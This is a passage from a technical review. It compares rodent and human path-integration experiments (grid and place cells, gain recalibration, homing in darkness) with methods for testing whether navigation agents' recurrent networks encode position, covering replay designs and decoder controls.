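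*Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* (2026) made a similar comparison with grid cells whose activity best matches where the animal was a moment earlier. The researchers recorded the same neurons while the animal foraged freely and while a motor moved it around the same 80 × 80 cm arena, with similar average speed and coverage. The mean grid score fell by 102%, from 0.86 during foraging to about zero during motorised movement, while tuning to head direction more than doubled.

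Terrazas, Krause and colleagues separated the signals further in *Self-motion and the hippocampal spatial metric*. They recorded from the hippocampus of rats that walked around a circular track, drove a car around it, or stayed still while the surroundings rotated. The rotating surroundings provide only optic flow. Driving adds vestibular signals from the balance organs of the inner ear, and walking also adds signals from the legs. According to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a 2024 review, the experiment gave evidence that all three contribute to the animal's measure of distance. Removing one of them might therefore change the gain of the hippocampal code without destroying it.

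Carrying an animal may also change how much attention it pays to its location. Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022) found in *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement* that the place code degraded extensively when mice stopped engaging with a virtual navigation task, even though they kept moving through the same environment. So a weaker place code during passive transport is not necessarily due to missing motor signals.

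*Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, a 2026 brain-imaging study in humans, found no grid-like signal when participants moved passively along identical paths while doing a memory task meant to keep them at least somewhat engaged. The study did not include active navigation, so it cannot show whether passive movement was the reason.

### Scaling vision and movement apart

In a gain manipulation, the animal moves itself, but its surroundings move past it at a rate that doesn't match its movement. *Principles governing the integration of landmark and self-motion cues* (Campbell, Ocko and colleagues, 2018) reports this manipulation in mice running through virtual environments. At a visual gain of 0.5, a mouse has to run 2 m to pass 1 m of virtual corridor.

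Border cells, which are active near the edges of an environment, responded to the landmarks. Grid cells responded to a combination of running, optic flow and landmarks. Optic flow had more influence when it was faster than expected, so speeding up the scene and slowing it down did not have equal and opposite effects.

Campbell and colleagues explained their recordings with a model of coupled oscillators that has two regimes. In one, the grid pattern stays aligned with the landmarks. In the other, it breaks away from them. A simple equation for two coupled oscillators has the same property:

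$$\frac{de}{dt} = \Delta - \kappa\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi e}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here e is the distance between the position in the grid code and the position the landmarks indicate. Δ is the speed at which the conflict drives the two apart, κ is the maximum speed at which the landmarks can pull them back together, and λ is the grid period. Suppose λ is 48 cm and κ is 10 cm/s. If Δ is 5 cm/s, the landmarks can offset it, and e settles at 4 cm. If Δ is 12 cm/s, they cannot, and e grows at an average of 6.6 cm/s. A decoder would show a small constant shift in the first case and steady drift in the second.

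The mice's behaviour followed the same principles as the recordings. In a separate task, they received water after running 200 cm from the point where visual cues appeared. The patterns on the floor, walls and ceiling changed randomly between trials, so the mice could not use them as landmarks. On trials without water, the mice still slowed down where they expected it, which showed how far they estimated they had run.

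When a landmark suddenly conflicts with path integration, an animal's place cells can also either follow the landmark or ignore it. The review *Is there a pilot in the brain?* describes an experiment in which Rotenberg and Muller rotated a prominent visual cue while a rat was in the arena. After a 45° rotation, the locations where the place cells fired almost always rotated with the cue. After a 180° rotation, they almost always stayed where they were. According to the review, 45° is a plausible error for path integration, but a 180° error is unlikely to arise so suddenly. As in the people Harootonian and colleagues studied, the size of the conflict seems to determine whether the landmark corrects the path integration estimate.

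#### Recalibrating the gain

If a conflict lasts long enough, the animal can change how it integrates self-motion. Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Recalibration of path integration in hippocampal place cells*, had rats run on a circular track while virtual landmarks moved in proportion to the rats' movement. They then switched the landmarks off and used the place cells to estimate the gain of the rats' path integration.

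For example, if the landmarks turn in the opposite direction to the rat at a fifth of its speed, one lap of the track takes the rat 1.2 laps relative to the landmarks. A place cell that follows the landmarks then fires every 300° of track. When the landmarks disappear, the same cell would fire every 360° if the rat's gain were still 1, or about every 327° if the gain had risen to 1.1.

Jayakumar and colleagues found prolonged recalibration of a predictable size. Secer and colleagues note that the gain changed in the direction that reduced the position error during the conflict, and that the encoded space expanded or contracted once the landmarks were gone.

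This change in the path integrator's gain is hard to detect while landmarks are present, because they override the integrator. Park, Madhav and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta frequency as a readout of path-integration recalibration*, report that theta frequency indicates the difference between the gain visible in the place cells and the integrator's hidden gain. A position decoder has no such signal. With strong landmarks, it could be accurate in the landmarks' frame of reference whether or not the gain had changed.

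The gain can also change for some kinds of movement and not others. *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics* (2025) reports that place cells and head-direction cells recalibrated identically while the animals moved forward, but that the head-direction cells did not show the recalibration when the animals stopped and turned their heads to look around.

Recalibration does not require landmarks. Deutschman (2024), in *Researchers find brains can tune their navigation system without landmarks*, describes an experiment by Madhav and colleagues in which rats walked around a dome with stripes projected on its walls. The stripes provided optic flow but did not mark particular places. When the stripes rotated opposite to the rats' direction of movement, hippocampal activity matched that expected of rats moving twice as fast. After the researchers turned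 the stripes off, the activity still corresponded to a speed higher than the rats' actual speed.

This experiment put two self-motion signals in conflict, optic flow and the signals from the rat's own walking. An agent that receives successive views and its previous action has the same two sources. The result shows that optic flow can change how an animal converts walking into distance, even when nothing the animal sees identifies its position.

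*Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* tested humans and monkeys as they steered with a joystick towards a target that had briefly flashed. Both species compensated when the researchers disturbed their movement, and both adapted when the joystick's gain changed. The monkeys performed worse when optic flow became less reliable, and the humans performed worse when it disappeared, so neither species was steering by its joystick commands alone.

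### Finding the way home in the dark

In darkness, animals lose most of the correction that landmarks provide, though self-motion and sensation do not directly conflict. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) trained 17 mice to leave a home base, find a lever on a circular arena 80 cm across, press it and return for food. They rotated the arena after every trial and moved the lever every fourth trial, so the mice could not learn a fixed route. After seven trials in the light, each session alternated between dark and light trials.

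The mice made larger homing errors in the dark than in the light, though they still did better than chance. Errors grew with the length of the path the mice had taken to find the lever, and this relationship was stronger in the dark. Both results fit path integration with drift, although Peng and colleagues could not completely rule out other cues.

Of the 5,746 neurons recorded, 931 were classified as grid cells from their activity during random foraging. During the homing task, the grid patterns disappeared from these cells' activity maps. Maps from two foraging sessions had a typical correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between foraging and homing maps was only 0.01 for dark trials and 0.02 for light trials, so darkness cannot be the main reason the patterns disappeared.

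The grid cells' code was still organised in the dark, but its relation to the room had changed. Pairs of cells that were active together during foraging were usually also active together in the dark, and the strengths of these relationships correlated at 0.89 between the two conditions.

Peng and colleagues trained a decoder on the foraging data to estimate the mouse's position within the repeating grid pattern, then added up the changes in that position to get a path. In darkness, the decoder identified the direction of movement better than chance in all 24 sessions they tested. However, they had chosen sessions in which the decoder worked well during foraging. Half of the sessions also came from one mouse, but the main conclusions held without it.

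The decoded paths became less accurate after the mouse reached the lever because the grid pattern had shifted to a new reference point. In 23 of the 24 sessions, the lever had a consistent position in the pattern during dark trials, even though its position in the room varied. The pattern shifted without rotating. A decoder trained to give room coordinates would lose accuracy at the lever, although the neurons still tracked movement from the lever.

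The pattern's orientation also drifted during the search, more so on long searches, and the pattern's shift to the lever did not remove this error. The direction of the drift correlated with the direction the mouse later took home, which suggests that the same error affected the grid code and the mouse's choice of route. The correlation does not show that the grid cells do the integrating, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether integration happens in the grid cell network or before it.

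The experiment also affects how to interpret the missing grid in Winter's passively transported rats. The neurons may have stopped working together, or an intact pattern may have kept shifting relative to the room, which would also remove the grid from an averaged map. The missing grid alone does not show which happened.

#### Starting in the dark

Studies disagree about whether grid cells keep their firing patterns when animals forage in darkness. *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* (Chen, Manson and colleagues, 2016) found severe disruption in mice, whereas earlier studies found that rats kept their grid patterns. *Effects of visual inputs on neural dynamics for coding of location* (2020) found weak patterns in mice that entered the arena in darkness. The patterns became much stronger in the light, then weakened in a second dark session but remained stronger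 than in the first. This result, from only nine cells in two mice, fits the idea that path integration needs a known starting position, which the mice could have obtained while the lights were on.

### Limits of the comparison with networks

Experimenters cannot remove one of an animal's movement signals as cleanly as they can change a network's input. In head-fixed virtual reality, the balance (vestibular) organs signal that the head is still, even when the scene moves at the correct speed. *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity* found that 20% of rats' place cells were active on a virtual track, compared with 45% on a real one. The virtual track also lacked other sensory cues, so the missing vestibular signals may account for only part of the difference.

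The brain also processes vestibular signals differently depending on the source of the movement. Cullen (2014), in *The neural encoding of self-generated and externally applied movement*, reviews evidence that the brain combines these signals with others starting at the first stage of processing, so they do not provide an absolute measure of head motion. Carrying a rat may therefore change its vestibular code as well as remove its walking signals. In a network, a researcher can replace the previous-action input and leave every other input unchanged. A blind agent with a GPS+Compass sensor can even keep receiving its correct position throughout the conflict, but no experiment can guarantee that an animal does.

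Unlike a network with frozen weights, the rats in the recalibration experiments could also learn by changing the connections between their neurons during the conflict. The network can adapt only through its hidden state, so any adaptation disappears when that state is reset.

Animal recordings also cover only a small part of the brain. Peng and colleagues' decoder became more precise as the number of recorded grid cells increased, so a poor result can mean only that the recording included too few neurons. A researcher can record an artificial network's entire hidden state, which rules out this explanation.

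None of these experiments reproduces partial replay exactly. In virtual reality with altered gain, the scene still responds to the animal's movements. In the experiment by Terrazas and colleagues with rotating surroundings, the scene moved independently of the rat, as a recording does, but the rat's body correctly signalled that it was stationary. In a partial replay, by contrast, the previous-action input can indicate a forward step that never happened.

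## How can one tell a lost position code from an artefact of replay?

If a decoder estimates an agent's position to within 0.2 m while the agent steers itself, but is off by 2 m when a researcher feeds the agent recorded observations, the network may have lost its position code. It may instead be correctly integrating false self-motion signals, or storing its position in a form the decoder wasn't trained on. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a short series of runs because they can set each input of an artificial network separately.

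### Checking the inputs and the replay

The series starts with a list of every input the network receives at each step. The list should come from the code, because published equations can omit inputs, as Wijmans and colleagues' main text omits the previous action. Besides images and velocity, an agent may receive its previous action and reward, the goal's coordinates, a position reading, and a flag that clears the hidden state when an episode ends. Some of these inputs carry movement information indirectly. For example, if the agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, it can estimate from its previous reward roughly how far it has just moved.

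The recording needs to include the initial hidden state and the true pose as well as all these inputs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged about thirty variables at every step, but they could not log the locations of all trees, rocks and lakes, which limited their study of landmarks. In a replay study, missing landmark locations would make it hard to tell when a view could have corrected the position estimate.

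Next comes a full replay. The researcher compares each recomputed hidden state with the recorded one, and the two should differ only by rounding error. If they differ by more, the step where the difference first appears helps to locate the fault:

- **At the first step:** the initial state, the weights or the image processing is wrong.
- **At the second step, when the first real previous action arrives:** the action input is probably wrong.
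- **Just after a reset:** the flag that clears the hidden state is probably missing.

Decoding accuracy is too coarse for this check. If the software feeds in every action one step early, a network that integrates its actions will estimate a position one step ahead of the body. With 0.25 m steps, the position error never exceeds 0.25 m and is easy to overlook. The hidden states, however, differ clearly.

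### Changing one thing at a time

Once the full replay works, the researcher can change one part of it and leave the rest alone. The predictions in the table are for a network that integrates the altered signal and gets no correction from its surroundings.

| What changes | How to change it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | Replace chosen "forward" actions with "no movement" | The estimate falls 0.25 m behind for each replacement on a straight path |
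| Velocity | Multiply forward speed by 0.9 | Every distance comes out 10% short |
| Initial state | Start from the state for a place 1 m away, with the same heading | A constant error of 1 m |
| Path | Impose a new path, with matching movement signals | No added error, if the network integrates equally well on unfamiliar paths |
| Weights | Use another checkpoint | The old decoder may fail, so the checkpoint needs its own |

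Scripted changes to the action input are better than the agent's current choices because the researcher knows the size and timing of every mismatch and can repeat it exactly. The changes should also vary in size. If the error doubles when the number of false actions doubles, the network is probably integrating them. A sudden collapse in accuracy beyond some number of false actions suggests that the inputs have become too unfamiliar for the network to process normally.

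### Crossing observations with movement signals

The central comparison independently varies whether the observations are live or recorded and whether the movement signals match them. In the live conditions, the agent steers and the simulator computes each view from the body's current position.

| | Matched movement signals | Mismatched movement signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Live observations** | Normal run | The body carries out the agent's choices, but the network receives altered movement signals |
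| **Recorded observations** | Full replay | Partial replay |

A simulator can run all four conditions. The live mismatch requires only a small software change to alter the previous action or velocity just before it enters the network. An agent without a movement input, such as Liu and Borisyuk's, cannot be tested in the mismatched conditions.

If decoding gets worse in both mismatched conditions but in neither matched one, the cause is the false signals, not the use of a recording. Worse decoding in the full replay suggests a fault in the recording or the software.

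If the position code is lost only in partial replay, there are two likely explanations. An agent that controls its own view may correct its position estimate, for instance by turning towards a landmark. The mismatch may also have been larger in the partial replay. To rule this out, both conditions should alter the same proportion of movements by the same amount.

If no condition shows a loss of the position code, the network may be ignoring the altered signal, correcting its estimate quickly from what it sees, or copying its position from a sensor. Repeating the test with the views blanked can help separate these explanations, although an agent that has always been able to see may respond badly to a blank view.

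False movement signals can also lead a live agent along unusual paths, which might themselves make decoding worse. To rule this out, a researcher can record the observations from the live mismatched run and replay them with the true actions. The two runs then have the same observations and differ only in their movement signals.

### Using two decoders and two positions

For each condition, the researcher should test one decoder trained on normal runs and another trained on data from that condition. The researcher should score both against the recorded position (where the body was) and the implied position (where the movement signals would have taken it). A second copy of the simulator can calculate the implied position by running the altered actions from the same start, which also shows where those actions would have led into a wall.

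The new decoder is necessary because an old one can fail while the information is still there. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a decoder reads only the first copy. Erasing that copy makes the decoder useless, but a newly trained one can still read y from (0, y). Jiang also tested this on small sequence models trained to track quantities such as nesting depth in brackets. After Jiang removed one direction that a decoder had used, a newly trained decoder's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases.

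In an invented example, an agent walks back and forth along a corridor, and its recorded positions have a standard deviation of 2 m. The researcher alters its previous actions so that the position they imply typically differs from the recorded one by 1.5 m, and this difference is unrelated to the recorded position. The network ignores visual input and integrates the altered actions. All errors are root-mean-square errors.

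| Method | Error for recorded position | Error for implied position |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average position | 2.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Decoder from normal runs, tested on normal runs | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Decoder from normal runs, tested in partial replay | 1.5 m | 0.2 m |
| New decoders trained and tested in partial replay | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |

The original decoder recovers the position implied by the altered actions with an error of 0.2 m, which shows that the position code is intact and follows those actions. If the decoder were scored only against the recorded position, most of the code would seem to be lost.

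The new decoder estimates the recorded position with an error of 1.2 m, compared with 2 m from guessing, but this does not mean that the network also tracks the body. The recorded and implied positions are correlated, so the implied position alone is enough to estimate the recorded one with an error of 1.2 m, and using the hidden state does not reduce that error.

This comparison works only if the mismatch varies. If the altered actions always registered 60% of the true movement, a new decoder could divide the network's estimate by 0.6 and recover the recorded position to within about 0.33 m. The researcher might then conclude that the network had tracked the body.

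Other combinations of results have different explanations:

- **The old decoder fails for both positions, but a new one succeeds for either:** the network still encodes a position but has changed how it does so.
- **New decoders succeed for both positions:** the network probably holds two estimates, one from its views and one from its movement signals.
- **The old decoder succeeds only for the recorded position:** the network is using its views or a position sensor.
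- **Every decoder fails for both positions:** the code may be lost, or it may have taken a form these decoders cannot read.

The last result needs the most caution. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies how to detect test questions in a language model's training data, summarises the consensus that a failed linear decoder is only weak evidence that information is absent. Researchers should therefore report a lost position code only if a more flexible decoder also fails.

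If the views only partly correct the network's estimate, the original decoder's output may lie between the implied and recorded positions. In the earlier 20-step example, with a correction strength of 0.2, the estimate was about 80% of the way from the implied position to the recorded one. Measuring this fraction over many runs is more informative than classing each run as a success or a failure.

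### Controls for the decoder

These comparisons are valid only if the network had a position code to begin with. A decoder can appear to find one in normal runs even when the network does not track position.

#### Elapsed time and habitual routes

If an agent usually takes the same route at the same speed, the number of steps since the start is enough to predict its position. A researcher can measure how accurate this prediction is by training a decoder on the step number alone.

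*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind for decoders that detect whether a video model has seen enough evidence to answer a question. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, timing alone scored between 0.686 and 0.819 when all the negative examples came from before the evidence appeared. Balancing the timing lowered the scores to between 0.579 and 0.683, still above chance.

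*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a related control that shuffles the correct labels among hidden states from the same place in the sequence. In navigation, the researcher would swap true positions between episodes at the same step number and train a control decoder on the swapped positions. This preserves the relation between time and position but breaks the link between each hidden state and the agent's position in that episode. If the real decoder does no better than the control, it may be using only the time.

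Assigning steps to the training and test sets at random can also inflate the decoder's score, because hidden states from neighbouring steps are nearly the same and near-copies end up in both sets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues avoided most of this overlap by testing on the last quarter of each episode. Holding out whole episodes is stricter, and holding out whole routes tests whether the decoder works on a path it has not seen.

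#### Position sensors

If an agent has a GPS+Compass sensor, a position decoder may just return the latest reading. A second decoder, trained on the current inputs alone, shows how much of the first decoder's score this can explain. The researcher can also add 1 m to every sensor reading from some step onwards, leaving the actions unchanged. If the decoded position jumps by 1 m, the network is copying the sensor. The blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues could pass every test with false actions by copying its sensor.

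#### Paths that cover too little ground

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) found that an agent's behaviour can inflate decoding results. The agents had to steer a machine with a few states into a rewarded state. They could see the symbols that moved the machine between states but not the states themselves, so they had to keep track of the current state, much as a path integrator keeps track of position. A network of the same type learned to track the state perfectly when trained on the correct states.

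Allchin trained agents on 153 such machines and tested linear decoders on data from the agents' own play and from random play. His measure of success compares the decoder's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common state:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

If an agent spends 80% of its time in one room, a decoder that names the right room 90% of the time has a recovery of only 0.5. With 0.5 as the pass mark, decoding failed on 106 machines in the agents' own play and on 112 in random play. Ten machines passed only in the agents' own play, because the agents had kept them in a narrow range of states.

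A navigation study can make the same comparison with imposed paths that cover the floor evenly and include loops and pauses. It should also show which parts of the floor the training and test paths covered, since a decoder trained in only one corridor may fail elsewhere even if the network tracks position well.

#### Decoders that do the work themselves

A decoder that receives the whole sequence of actions can work out the position by adding them up, so it should receive only one hidden state at a time. Even then, it may be able to reconstruct the position from a network that merely retains traces of its recent inputs. This is easiest when velocity is given along fixed axes, because position is then a weighted sum of past inputs, which a linear decoder can compute. Jiang makes the same point about nesting depth. It is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so it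 is easy to read from any network that keeps those counts.

An untrained network with the same architecture and inputs shows how much the decoder can achieve in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing trained networks with untrained and partly trained ones, because common analysis methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In a partial replay, the untrained network should receive the same altered actions as the trained one.

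A further control measures how much the decoder can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained decoders on random labels, which only the decoder could learn. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels. On one language task, linear decoders were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. A study that uses a flexible decoder to look for a lost position code should therefore report the decoder's selectivity. Otherwise, it may mistake what the decoder learned for a position code in the network.

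For coordinates, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports the decoder's error as a percentage of the error from a control trained on shuffled targets. An error of 0.3 m against a control error of 1.5 m gives 20%. A full shuffle also removes the relation between time and position, so this control is easier to beat than one that shuffles targets only within each step number.

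### When to prescribe the trajectory

A prescribed trajectory is best for comparing position codes between checkpoints of the same agent. If each checkpoint follows its own policy, later checkpoints may take straighter routes, and that alone may make position easier to decode.

Some quantities, however, make sense only on the agent's own path. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (2025)* used decoders to study how a recurrent agent plans in the puzzle game Sokoban. The researchers collected separate data for each checkpoint because the decoded quantities depended on what the agent itself would do. On an imposed path, the agent's plan may be unrelated to the body's next move, but the body's position is well defined whoever chose the actions.

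The choice of route can favour one checkpoint over another. A route from a late checkpoint may be unfamiliar to an early one that still wanders, and an early checkpoint's route may be unfamiliar to a late one. Taking half the routes from each and reporting the results separately would show how much familiarity matters. Liu and Borisyuk's advice to also record agents under their own policies still applies, because a position code that works on familiar routes could fail on both sets of imposed routes.
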